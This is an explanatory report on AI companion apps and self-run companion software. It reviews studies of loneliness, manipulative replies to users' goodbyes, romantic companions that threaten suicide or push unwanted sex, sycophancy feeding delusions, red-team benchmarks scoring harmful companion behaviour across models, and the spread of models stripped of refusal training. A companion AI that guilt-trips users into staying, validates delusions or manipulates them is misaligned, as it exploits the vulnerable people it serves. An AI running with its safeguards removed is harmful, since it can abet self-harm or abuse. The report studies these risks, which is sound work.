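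In an experiment, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*) blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and met more people face to face. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 among those who answered a follow-up survey. General wellbeing did not change significantly.

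The participants were not companion users, and 84% of them used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Even so, some said that during the block they had asked friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked the chatbot. If a chatbot used mainly for productivity can displace a little human contact, one built for companionship could presumably displace more. However, all the participants knew which group they were in, and people who expect a break from AI to do them good may report that it did.

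### When the user says goodbye

Hosted companions sometimes try to stop people from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving.

Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example because it provoked guilt or ignored the goodbye. PolyBuzz (59%) and Talkie (57%) had the highest rates, followed by Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish, a wellness app, had none. The paper's headline rate of 37% leaves out Flourish, and the rate across all six apps is 31%.

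The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and receive a randomly chosen reply. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table gives averages from both experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
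|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Role-play of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper reports that manipulative replies increased engagement "by up to 14×". That figure applies only to the number of messages, and only to replies that hinted at something left unsaid. Time spent chatting rose about sixfold, but this was only 82 extra seconds. Each participant had a single paid session with an unfamiliar companion, and De Freitas and colleagues did not measure whether such replies bring people back the next day.

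The hint worked best, and only about 4% of a sample of people who wrote back after it reacted negatively. Curiosity about what the companion had to say explained the effect better than enjoyment did. People mostly responded to the cruder tactics with irritation or politeness. Across all the manipulative replies, three-quarters of the people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving.

In long relationships, companions can behave much worse. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and started unwanted sexual exchanges. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up.

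The researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached people who had already posted about their experiences, so the interviews show what can happen but not how often it does. Still, the chat histories make the accounts more reliable than they would be if they relied on memory alone.

### Teenagers

About three-quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion, according to a 2025 survey that Zhang and colleagues cite. Because the long trials above tested adults, much of the evidence on teenage dependence comes from what young people write online.

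Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts. The posters described companions as a source of comfort and a place to rehearse difficult conversations or try out an identity. They also described neglecting schoolwork, replacing friends and being unable to stop. Many knew that the companion was artificial but still felt guilt, obligation or grief, so a pop-up reminding them that they are talking to a machine would probably do little for them.

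A language model estimated the writers' ages from clues such as mentions of parents and exams, and nobody checked their actual ages. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95% of those the model labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. More importantly, the search favoured posts that mentioned both attachment and distress, so the results describe what overreliance is like but can't be used to estimate how many teenagers experience it.

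*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 334 Reddit entries about compulsive chatbot use among people of any age. Some users became absorbed in role-play, some treated the chatbot as a friend or partner, and others could not stop asking it questions. All three groups were drawn to getting exactly what they wanted with very little effort. Critics object that "addiction" is too strong a word because few studies show that chatbots have seriously damaged people's lives. The paper acknowledges this dispute.

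### Delusions and self-harm

The most serious reported harms are also the hardest to study. A trial with 2,000 participants and no crises would still be compatible with a crisis rate of about 1 in 670 (when nothing happens in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit is roughly 3/*n*). In a service with a million users, that would be about 1,500 people. Trials also monitor their participants closely. Kirk and colleagues were right to do this throughout theirs, but it made a crisis less likely than in ordinary use.

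In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in a Florida federal court over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its characters and that the service lacked adequate protections for children. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the companion contributed to his death.

Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told his Replika companion about the plan, and it had encouraged him. In 2023, a British judge found that he had been psychotic and sentenced him to nine years. The conviction does not establish whether he would have stayed at home if the companion had argued with him.

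The likely mechanism is that chatbots agree with their users. Fang and colleagues cite research showing that chatbots tend to repeat a user's beliefs even when they are false. For most people this is just irritating or flattering, but someone who is losing touch with reality needs a companion that expresses doubt. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm chatbot raised people's belief that AI is really conscious by 5 points on a 100-point scale. That small shift is far from a delusion, and most participants still thought AI was not conscious.

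Companions can also fail users at risk of self-harm by missing signs of distress or responding badly to them. De Freitas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a small share of companion users disclosed a mental health crisis and the chatbots often responded inadequately. In the voice trial, which used ChatGPT with the safeguards OpenAI had in place at the time, classifiers flagged 3 to 4% of spoken replies for overlooking distress and not suggesting that the user contact another person.

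*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, describes dependency and the loss of human contact as documented in some groups of users but not proven across the population as a whole. Evidence on delusions and suicide is even more limited. The reassuring averages from the trials don't rule out these cases, because severe harm to a few people can occur even if the average effect is zero.

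### What carries over to self-run software

Chen and Hiniker attribute companions' clinging behaviour to companies that profit when users stay. Volunteer developers lack that motive, but their companions could still cling to users. Character.ai advertises characters created by its users, and the farewell study could not separate the effect of the company's instructions from that of the model's training or the character's written personality. A character card describing a jealous girlfriend may be enough to make a self-run companion beg the user to stay.

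Participants in the voice trial talked far less than someone might with a home companion, which makes the results harder to apply. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over four weeks. Someone who chats to a home companion while cooking, eating and watching television could reach that total in one evening, and no company can impose a session limit. The heaviest user in the trial averaged 28 minutes a day. Nobody knows whether the link between use and loneliness continues, levels off or gets steeper above that level, particularly with a companion that also speaks unprompted.

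Self-run software also lets users adjust the companion's personality. In the warmth trial, people liked moderately warm versions best, at a setting of about +0.5, and found the warmest ones off-putting. Attachment peaked at the same setting. Users who keep editing a character card until the companion feels right may therefore settle on roughly the personality that is hardest to give up. They can also edit out whatever irritates them, including disagreement. A hosted service can offer similar controls, but it can also limit them.

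An agreeable character with automatic memory could be risky for someone in the early stages of psychosis. GLaDOS can store a joke as a fact, so it could also store a user's claim that the neighbours are pumping gas through the wall. The delusion would then be part of the model's information about the world. No trial has tested this, but it follows from how the software works.

When a companion runs at home, no company is looking for signs of a crisis. If it talks through a loudspeaker, a parent or flatmate might overhear it, but this doesn't help people who live alone. A text app on a locked phone doesn't give parents or flatmates even that chance to notice.

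In some ways self-run software is easier on users. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. Nobody else can remove a feature from a companion whose application, memory and model are all on the user's own computer. Leaving may be easier too. Shen and colleagues quote a Character.AI message telling people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". A self-run companion has no account to delete. The user can close the program and remove the folder, although anyone who keeps a backup can restore the same character within minutes.

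## What changes when the user swaps the model

A user who restores a companion from a backup can also connect it to a different language model by editing a few lines of text. When researchers had ten models play the same set of companion characters, the share of conversations in which the model behaved harmfully ranged from under 4% to over 43%, depending on the model.

### Three settings

GLaDOS selects its backend with the same three settings as Open-LLM-VTuber: an address, a model name and an access key. The instructions by dnhkng start with the model Llama 3.2 and Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own computer, so the address points to that computer and the key stays blank. To switch to another local model, the user downloads it with one command and changes the model name. To use a remote model, the user also changes the address and adds a key. GLaDOS comes with example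 settings for MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, and for OpenRouter, which passes requests to models from many companies.

The shared request format that makes swapping easy is the one OpenAI uses for its own models. Each request contains the model's name and a list of messages. Each message has a role, which is "system" for standing instructions, "user" for what the person said, or "assistant" for the model's replies. The server returns the next assistant message.

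After a swap, the new model receives the old model's replies under the "assistant" label, so it continues the conversation as if it had written them. This helps keep the character consistent. But if the old model repeatedly insulted the user, the new one would start with those insults as examples of how to talk.

The request and reply format does not indicate whether a model will refuse harmful requests. The application sends the same requests to an ordinary model as to one whose safeguards have been removed, and receives replies in the same form.

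The model can also change when the user hasn't touched the settings, because a provider can alter a model and keep its name. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from hosted services. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter ChatGPT users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT also began automatically sending some emotionally sensitive conversations to a different model, and some users complained about the interruption.

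### What stays and what changes

The application keeps the character, voice, memories and permissions. Most of the rest depends on the model's training and on whoever runs it.

| Part of the companion | After a swap |
|---|---|
| Character card | Same text, but the new model may follow it more or less closely |
| Voice | Same |
| Saved facts and old conversations | Same, though the new model may choose different things to save |
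| Permission to use tools | Same |
| Refusals | Stricter, looser or absent, depending on the model |
| Response to a crisis | Depends on the new model's training and on any instructions in the card |
| Message filters | The new provider's filters, or none if the model runs at home |
| Logs of conversations | The new provider may keep them; the old provider may still have earlier ones |

Users can easily overlook that permissions carry over when they swap the model. A user who lets a cautious model control the lights and a web browser has given that access to the application, which will carry out the same requests from the next model.

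A model that follows the system prompt more closely can make a companion safer or less safe, depending on the character card. It helps if the card tells the companion to suggest a helpline when the user mentions suicide, but makes things worse if the card describes a partner who punishes the user for seeing friends. A new model can also change a character whose card stays the same. After Character.AI introduced a model called PipSqueak 2, users complained that characters had become repetitive and no longer matched their earlier personalities, according to Do and colleagues.

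In GLaDOS, swapping the model may affect more than conversation. A language model also determines whether the companion speaks unprompted, and the observer agent, which corrects the companion's behaviour, appears to rely on one too. If they all use the same backend, the swap also replaces the model used to monitor the companion.

The companion sends stored preferences and past conversation with every request, so a user who tries five remote providers in a month may leave parts of the same private history with five companies.

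### Ten models in the same roles

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CompanionEval, a test that comes close to a controlled model swap. It sends character cards directly to each model, without a companion application or hosted service in between. The results therefore apply to models that people can plug into self-run software, but not to the software itself.

The test uses 13 categories of harm from *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2025) by Renwen Zhang and colleagues. Nine are fairly general: sexual misconduct, antisocial behaviour, physical aggression, misinformation, verbal abuse, hate speech, substance abuse, self-harm and suicide, and privacy violations. The other four concern the relationship: disregard for the user's feelings, control, manipulation and infidelity. Infidelity here means behaviour that a user could reasonably experience as cheating, such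 as the companion declaring love for someone else.

The test works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 5 broke the categories down into 135 specific behaviours, such as making users doubt an accurate memory. The researchers checked all of them.
2. For each category, the researchers sampled 100 fictional users from a pool of 20,725 in total. The users differed in traits such as age, mood, money worries and number of close friends. This produced 1,300 settings.
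3. GPT-4o wrote a companion to suit each user and a situation that could bring out the behaviour under test.
4. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, with instructions to press for that behaviour. The model under test played the companion and did not know what the test was looking for.
5. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the companion had shown the behaviour.

Each model went through all 1,300 settings four times, in separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. For conversations of *K* turns, the attack success rate (ASR) is:

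ASR@*K* = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ) / *n*

Here *y* is 1 for a conversation the judge labelled unsafe and 0 for one it labelled safe, and *n* is the number of completed conversations. *n* was always slightly below 1,300 because Gemini's safety filter cut off 1.58% of conversations. The judge's labels were checked against human labels for about 390 conversations, and agreement was 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

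The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Weights | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 1.24 | 3.50 | 5.09 | 5.39 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 3.49 | 6.98 | 8.21 | 8.12 | 6.70 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Open | 2.72 | 6.93 | 8.44 | 9.86 | 6.99 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Open | 3.73 | 8.42 | 10.13 | 9.62 | 7.97 |
| MiniMax-M3 | Open | 2.63 | 10.30 | 14.78 | 18.45 | 11.54 |
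| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Closed | 9.00 | 20.14 | 27.44 | 32.21 | 22.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 12.02 | 25.55 | 32.76 | 38.98 | 27.33 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 16.93 | 35.08 | 44.05 | 49.84 | 36.48 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | Closed | 23.18 | 39.70 | 48.59 | 51.06 | 40.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 23.02 | 40.49 | 51.30 | 57.91 | 43.18 |
| Mean of all ten | | 9.80 | 19.71 | 25.08 | 28.14 | 20.68 |

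Open-weight models averaged 19.4% and closed ones 22.0%. With only five models in each group, the difference means little, but it suggests that open weights alone are not a useful warning sign. The choice of model matters much more. On this test, switching from MiniMax-M3, the default in GLaDOS's example settings for MiniMax, to Qwen3-32B would raise the rate of harmful conversations from about one in nine to more than two in five. Qwen3-32B is a realistic choice for home use because a compressed copy fits on one high-end graphics card.

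The mean rate nearly tripled between one turn and seven, partly because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. Only 16% of the failures in seven-turn conversations began with the first reply, so a test that asks a single question would miss most of them. But the risk did not keep growing with every turn. Among conversations that had stayed safe so far, about 6% failed at each of the second and third replies and about 3% at each of the sixth and seventh, calculated from Liao and colleagues' figures. The models most prone to failure had often failed by then, which may explain the drop. The rising rates in the table are therefore not a sound basis for estimating the risk over months of companionship.

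Liao and colleagues also conclude that models with few general failures can still do badly on relational harms. Among the five models with the lowest overall failure rates, the average rate was 9.54% in the four relational categories and 6.37% in the nine general ones. Infidelity accounts for nearly all of that gap, since the other three relational categories average about 6.5%. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 27% of the infidelity tests, and those failures made up more than half of its total.

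A model with a low overall score can still have a serious weakness in one category, but there is little evidence that the safest models have a broader relational weakness. People will also disagree about how much infidelity matters. A companion that mentions another lover could devastate a user who thinks of it as a spouse, but a user writing a soap opera with it may have wanted that plot.

These rates do not predict how often a companion would harm an ordinary user, because the simulated user was trying to make it fail. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user because it provoked the most failures. In a smaller comparison with three companion models, the overall failure rate was 18.65% when Gemini played the user and 5.13% when GPT-4o mini did. The ranking of the safest models also depended on which model played the user. GPT-5.6 Luna did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash when Gemini played the user,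 but slightly worse when Luna did. The test is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-32B differ in safety, but weaker evidence of differences between models only a few points apart.

Seven turns is also a very short time in the life of a companion. The models had no memories from earlier weeks, no camera and no chance to speak unprompted. Nor did the researchers test any safeguard-removed models, which people running their own software can easily choose. Such a model would probably do worse than the original, but CompanionEval gives no estimate of how much worse. (The same project used the failures to train a guard model, CompanionGuard.)

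### Why another study found 65%

Wei, Zhang and Tyson (*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, NDSS security conference, 2026) tested 16 hosted services, including Character.AI and JanitorAI, where people talk to characters that other users have made. The characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of questions on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models.

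The researchers used 5,000 questions from SALAD-Bench, a safety test that covers subjects such as fraud, security threats and illegal activities. On each service, 100 popular characters and 100 randomly chosen ones answered 50 questions each. Every question started a new chat, and the researchers asked it twice in a row because some services cut answers short and some characters always open with the same line. An automated judge rated the combined answer from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

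The gap between 65.1% and CompanionEval's mean of 20.68% doesn't show that hosted services are three times as dangerous as the models alone, because the benchmarks test different behaviour and judge it by different standards. SALAD-Bench mostly tests whether a character will produce harmful material, such as a plan for a crime, while much of CompanionEval tests how the companion treats the user, under pressure that can build over several turns. SALAD-Bench's judge could count any unsafe content, while CompanionEval's checked for one specified behaviour. Qwen3-32B, the only model in both studies, gave unsafe answers to fewer than 25% of the SALAD-Bench questions but averaged 43.18% on CompanionEval.

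Even within the character study, the gap between 65.1% and 17.7% has several possible causes. The services differed from the general-purpose models in their characters, filters and often the underlying model. Wei and colleagues suspect that training for role-play weakened the models' safeguards. But characters on the same service also differed in safety by more than chance would explain, which suggests that the character card matters too.

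That would also apply to the cards that SillyTavern users download. Popular characters gave more unsafe answers than random ones on 13 of the 16 services, although the difference was statistically significant on only eight. If downloaded cards follow the same pattern, the most popular ones may be among the riskier ones. Wei and colleagues did not run the same cards on several models, which would be needed to separate the effect of the card from that of the model.

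### What users notice

People who move a companion to another model tend to judge the result by its manner. In July 2026, new Chinese rules on human-like AI services took effect, and several companies restricted or withdrew user-created companions. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 discussions on the social network RedNote in which people described rebuilding their companions on other services or on their own computers.

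Some users felt that the companion had come back. Others found that it felt like a stranger even with the same instructions and saved conversations, and one compared the experience to losing a lover a second time. In one discussion, people described a familiar voice and image but reasoning that seemed only partly familiar. In self-run software, the voice can stay the same after a swap, so it gives no sign that anything has changed. Someone else in the house, such as a child who talks to the companion after school, might not know that a parent had replaced the model that morning.

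Even users who pay close attention to a companion's manner may miss changes in its safety. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) gave three OpenAI models the same short system prompt and scripted messages. They ran 14 emotionally difficult conversations five times with each model, and an automated judge scored every reply from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
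|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy between the models were small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in recognising a crisis and avoiding harmful advice were not. In a conversation where a minor disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8. GPT-5-mini did worse in a conversation about panic attacks, where it scored 7.64 for avoiding harmful advice and GPT-4o scored 9.68. A user who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini could therefore get better crisis recognition when disclosing self-harm but more harmful advice about panic attacks.

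Keeman and Keeman found that models can score alike on empathy and still differ in how they handle a crisis. This is more useful than their answer to the thousands of people who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o and said that newer models had lost their empathy. That answer goes further than the empathy scores support. Nearly all the scores were close to 9, leaving little room to detect a difference, and an automated judge may miss changes in humour or rhythm that matter to someone who has talked to a model every day for a year.

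### Grief when someone else changes the model

Many users think of the companion as separate from the model that writes its words. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), some see the model as a medium through which their companion speaks, and describe a company's update as something done to the companion, such as wiping its memories. Users who think this way may also see a refusal as the company silencing their companion, which would make a model without safeguards more appealing.

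When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, its users' posts showed more signs of mourning, poor mental health and anger at the company. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) attributes this to users feeling that their companion was no longer the same individual. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes later work in which Replika's change provoked stronger signs of loss than OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, game character or car, but less than a pet.

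Do and colleagues collected 30 cases in which a company changed or ended a companion, four of which involved a new or altered backend model. For 19 of the cases, they compared Reddit posts from the 90 days before the change with posts from the two weeks after it. The odds that an automated classifier would detect anxiety in a post rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it would detect suicidal expression rose by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had shown suicidal expression before a change, that increase would bring the share to about 2.2%.

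The estimate for suicidal expression is uncertain enough that there may have been no change, and a classifier's label is not a diagnosis. The researchers left out most changes that had not provoked complaints, so their sample is weak evidence about ordinary updates. The increases were larger when users lost something they had been able to do with the companion. Only one of the four backend changes caused such a loss, so replacing a model may often be less upsetting than closing a service.

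Users may also sense a change when none has been announced. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that model updates and loss made up 16.73% of discussions in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Some members reported that a companion's personality had drifted while the model's version stayed the same. The provider may have quietly altered something, or the members may have noticed the ordinary randomness in a model's replies. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) points out that users can't decline an update and have no record of what changed. Without that record, they usually can't tell which explanation is right.

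### Choosing a model that nobody else can change

A downloaded model avoids this problem. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied posts from 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, and found that consistency was one of the main attractions of doing so. One member complained that unannounced changes to a remote model had broken their work, and another had received wildly different answers to the same prompt.

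Forum members also wanted to keep personal data away from companies and to experiment without paying for every request. Some disliked the filters on commercial models, which one member compared to "a dull knife that can't cut", and used altered models for horror stories or erotic role-play. The forum is for enthusiasts with many kinds of projects, so its posts don't establish how common these motives are among people with AI companions.

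Several people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (2026) had moved a companion out of ChatGPT because they thought OpenAI was inconsiderate of people with AI companions. Most of those moves were to other companies' models, but one person chose local models. Many interviewees said the companion had encouraged the move, though the model may simply have been agreeing with a plan the user already had.

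Running a model at home also has drawbacks. Members of r/LocalLLaMA complained about difficult installation and weaker models, and one calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at its limit for six years before it cost less than using OpenAI's models. On RedNote, someone advised to rebuild a companion locally replied that they did not own a computer. Yuan and colleagues report that another user warned that a home-built program can lose access to a company's model if it still relies on one.

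A model stored on a user's own computer still needs other software to run. Lee and colleagues found that new versions of this software sometimes could not open older model files. One forum member responded by making KoboldCpp, a separate version designed primarily for stability.

A downloaded model stays the same, faults included, until its owner switches to another, and an owner who loves the companion as it is has a strong reason not to switch. GPT-4o, for example, responded weakly to a minor who disclosed self-harm. It was not available to download, but if it had been, its admirers could have kept using it indefinitely with that fault.

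## Models with their safeguards removed, and how they are misused

The owner of a downloaded model can also change it deliberately, or download a version that someone else has already changed. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, gave unsafe requests to 20 altered models, which complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. The requests covered subjects such as election disinformation and instructions for crimes. These requests did not test how an altered model treats a lonely or suicidal person who has asked for nothing dangerous, a situation a companion is more likely to face.

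### What refusal training does

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing, some of which describes weapons, abuse and suicide. Its developers then train it in how to behave. People or other models rate its answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This teaches the model to refuse to help build a bomb but to explain how fireworks work. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the broadcaster NPR, points out that models still answer some harmful requests and refuse some innocent ones.

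Refusal training makes a model less likely to use some of what it has learned, but the knowledge stays in the weights. Altering the weights can undo most of this training cheaply and with little damage to the model's other abilities.

Altered models usually still refuse some requests. Those in Sokhansanj's test refused about a fifth. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of altered models and the programs that use them, measured how often models answered without a standard phrase of refusal. Altered models did so 69% of the time and ordinary ones 23%. The rate for altered models was 89% on malware but only 40% on adult content, so someone who picks an "uncensored" model for erotic stories may still be refused. Each subject had only five prompts, so the differences between subjects are rough.

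### How many there are

The most detailed count of models with their safeguards removed is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which the AI security company 10a Labs published in September. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, for 55 telltale words and phrases, some of them Chinese or Japanese. It also collected everything published by 15 people or groups already known for altering many models.

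This produced 17,727 candidate repositories, the folders in which people publish models or data. GPT-5 then rejected 30% as false matches and linked the other 12,360 to safeguard removal.

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original altered models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| Blends of altered models with other models | 547 |
| Datasets for training models to behave harmfully | 178 |
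| Total | 12,360 |

The total counts repositories, not distinct models, and two-thirds of the repositories are copies. 10a Labs didn't check GPT-5's decisions against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. The search also left out other hosting sites and anything people share privately.

NPR's count is narrower because it includes only models labelled "abliterated", which refers to one way of removing refusals. Hugging Face listed about 600 of these in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026. In the census, the number of original altered models published each month also rose sharply, from about 89 until late 2025 to about 338 after the release of a tool that automates the alterations.

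The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* recorded 43.1 million downloads across 8,608 repositories of models with their safeguards removed by September 2025. These figures don't measure how many people use the models, since one person can download a model many times. For comparison, one popular unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads.

### Why deleting a model may not remove it

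Compressed copies of altered models need less memory, so they are easier to run on home computers. They also make the models hard to withdraw. If Hugging Face deletes an original, copies remain under other accounts, on other sites and on the computers of people who downloaded them. 10a Labs concludes that removing originals does little to reduce supply.

10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies for every original. One publisher, whose 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, raised that average considerably. The other originals averaged about 1.9 copies. 10a Labs does not say how many originals had no copies, so an obscure model might disappear if its publisher deleted it.

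Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies, while at least 1,055 accounts published the original altered models. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs says those models still circulate as further copies, but doesn't say how many. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives firmer evidence that such models spread, having found a third of its 11,598 altered models on at least one other hosting site.

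### How many of the applications are companions

10a Labs also searched GitHub for programs that use altered models. From 44,705 candidates, it identified 1,643 applications that integrate, recommend or default to one. The census has no category for companions, but it lists 76 applications for sexual role-play and 16 for sexual storytelling, together less than 6% of the total. Another 37%, or about 600, are general-purpose "uncensored" chatbots, any of which could be companions.

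The census would probably also miss many companions that people run on altered models, because GitHub has no record of which model someone later connects to an application at home. SillyTavern, for example, works with almost any backend, but the census would count it only if its published files pointed users to an altered model.

Most of the sexual role-play and storytelling projects seem to be small. They had 3.7 stars on average, and the most popular had 81, compared with tens of thousands for AIRI or SillyTavern.

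GPT-5 classed a quarter of all 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as "ambiguous", apparently with no category for harmless ones. Two security professionals read 229 such applications for *Consiglieres in the Shadow* and judged most of them benign. They found that 14 served malicious purposes, of which 11 were for sexual role-play and three for sexual storytelling. By that standard, a sexual story counts as malicious even if every character is an adult, so neither study is a good measure of how many of these applications hurt anyone.

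### What removal takes away and what may survive

Removing a model's refusals leaves much of its other behaviour in place, possibly including its warmth. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR about altered models with a "bubbly persona" that responded enthusiastically to the idea of making a bomb. He worries that such a model could encourage someone who has no other social contact.

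This observation comes from demonstrations, and no study appears to have compared the warmth of altered models with that of their originals. If warmth does survive the alteration, a companion could approve of a dangerous plan in the same friendly tone that made its owner fond of it.

The evidence is better on how removing safeguards affects replies to a suicidal user. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, suppressed refusal in two small open-weight models and gave them social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. An automated judge checked whether each reply named the risk of suicide or self-harm and whether it had any of 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, giving false information or agreeing with a harmful belief.

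| Source of posts | Model | Replies naming the risk: before → after | Replies with at least one fault: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit forum on suicide | Phi-4-mini | 49.8% → 38.4% | 44.7% → 71.4% |
| Reddit forum on suicide | Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% → 52.6% | 48.2% → 71.9% |
| Self-harm dataset | Phi-4-mini | 55.4% → 40.6% | 35.3% → 59.7% |
| Self-harm dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.3% → 61.6% | 31.0% → 48.6% |
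| X (formerly Twitter) | Phi-4-mini | 33.3% → 18.1% | 26.8% → 42.8% |
| X (formerly Twitter) | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.4% → 39.1% | 21.7% → 21.7% |

Suppressing refusal made both models name the risk less often on every set of posts, and made faulty replies more common in five of the six comparisons. A random change of the same size had much less effect, so tampering alone does not explain the damage. A plausible explanation is that a refusal often mentions suicide and suggests a helpline, while the reply that replaces it may do neither.

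The starting figures look bad partly because of how the researchers chose the posts. They included every post that the unaltered model had refused to engage with and about as many that it had answered. Across the full collections, Phi-4-mini had refused to engage with 21 to 28% of posts and Llama-3.1-8B with 10 to 19%. These refusals are also failures, because the people posting had described their distress and had not asked for a method.

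The models answered single posts, without a character card or any memory of the person. They were also not the kind of altered models that people download, many of which have had further training. Of the altered models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 3,446 were labelled for sexual or dark role-play. A model trained on thousands of grim stories might treat a suicidal remark as part of the story.

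Even unaltered models give harmful or inappropriate replies about mental health crises. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested several of them on different crises, and every model gave the most such replies on self-harm, followed by suicidal thoughts.

Nobody appears to have measured how removing a model's safeguards affects the way a companion treats its user in ordinary conversation, such as whether it becomes more controlling, jealous or cruel.

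### Sexual role-play with child characters

In January 2024, Chub AI, a website for sharing character cards, offered more than 500 scenarios for sexual role-play with child characters. *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, a *Fortune* article by Weiss and Sternlicht (2024), reported that these were the most popular scenarios on the site. The role-play was in text, although the characters were advertised with drawings.

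Chub's founder, who uses the name Lore, created the site after Character.AI cracked down on sexual chats. At first, users uploaded scenarios and tried each other's. In July 2023 the site added a paid chat service built on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and by the time *Fortune* reported on it, the site's revenue had passed $1 million a year. Meta's terms prohibited such content, but the company gave *Fortune* no example of acting against a violator.

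Lore said he did not moderate the scenarios themselves and compared the site to a fan fiction archive. The report describes Chub as it was nearly three years ago and doesn't establish how the site's version of Llama 2 differed from Meta's.

Muah.AI, a hosted service for erotic role-play with more than 14,000 active users, has a clearer link to models with their safeguards removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified two of its backends as altered open-weight models that the company had renamed. Subscribers could talk to characters in live voice calls. Muah.AI had banned prompts about child sexual abuse and begun to delete them after press reports, but some users posted new ones that disguised the theme.

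Although Character.AI filters what creators type, *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) describes finding a character there whose description included the word "pedophile". The researchers reported the character to the company.

Reporting a character to a website can get it deleted, but there is no one to report it to when it runs on a user's own computer. A character card is just text, so a user can save a copy before the site takes it down and run it on a model with its safeguards removed. No one knows how many people do this, because the conversations can stay on their computers.

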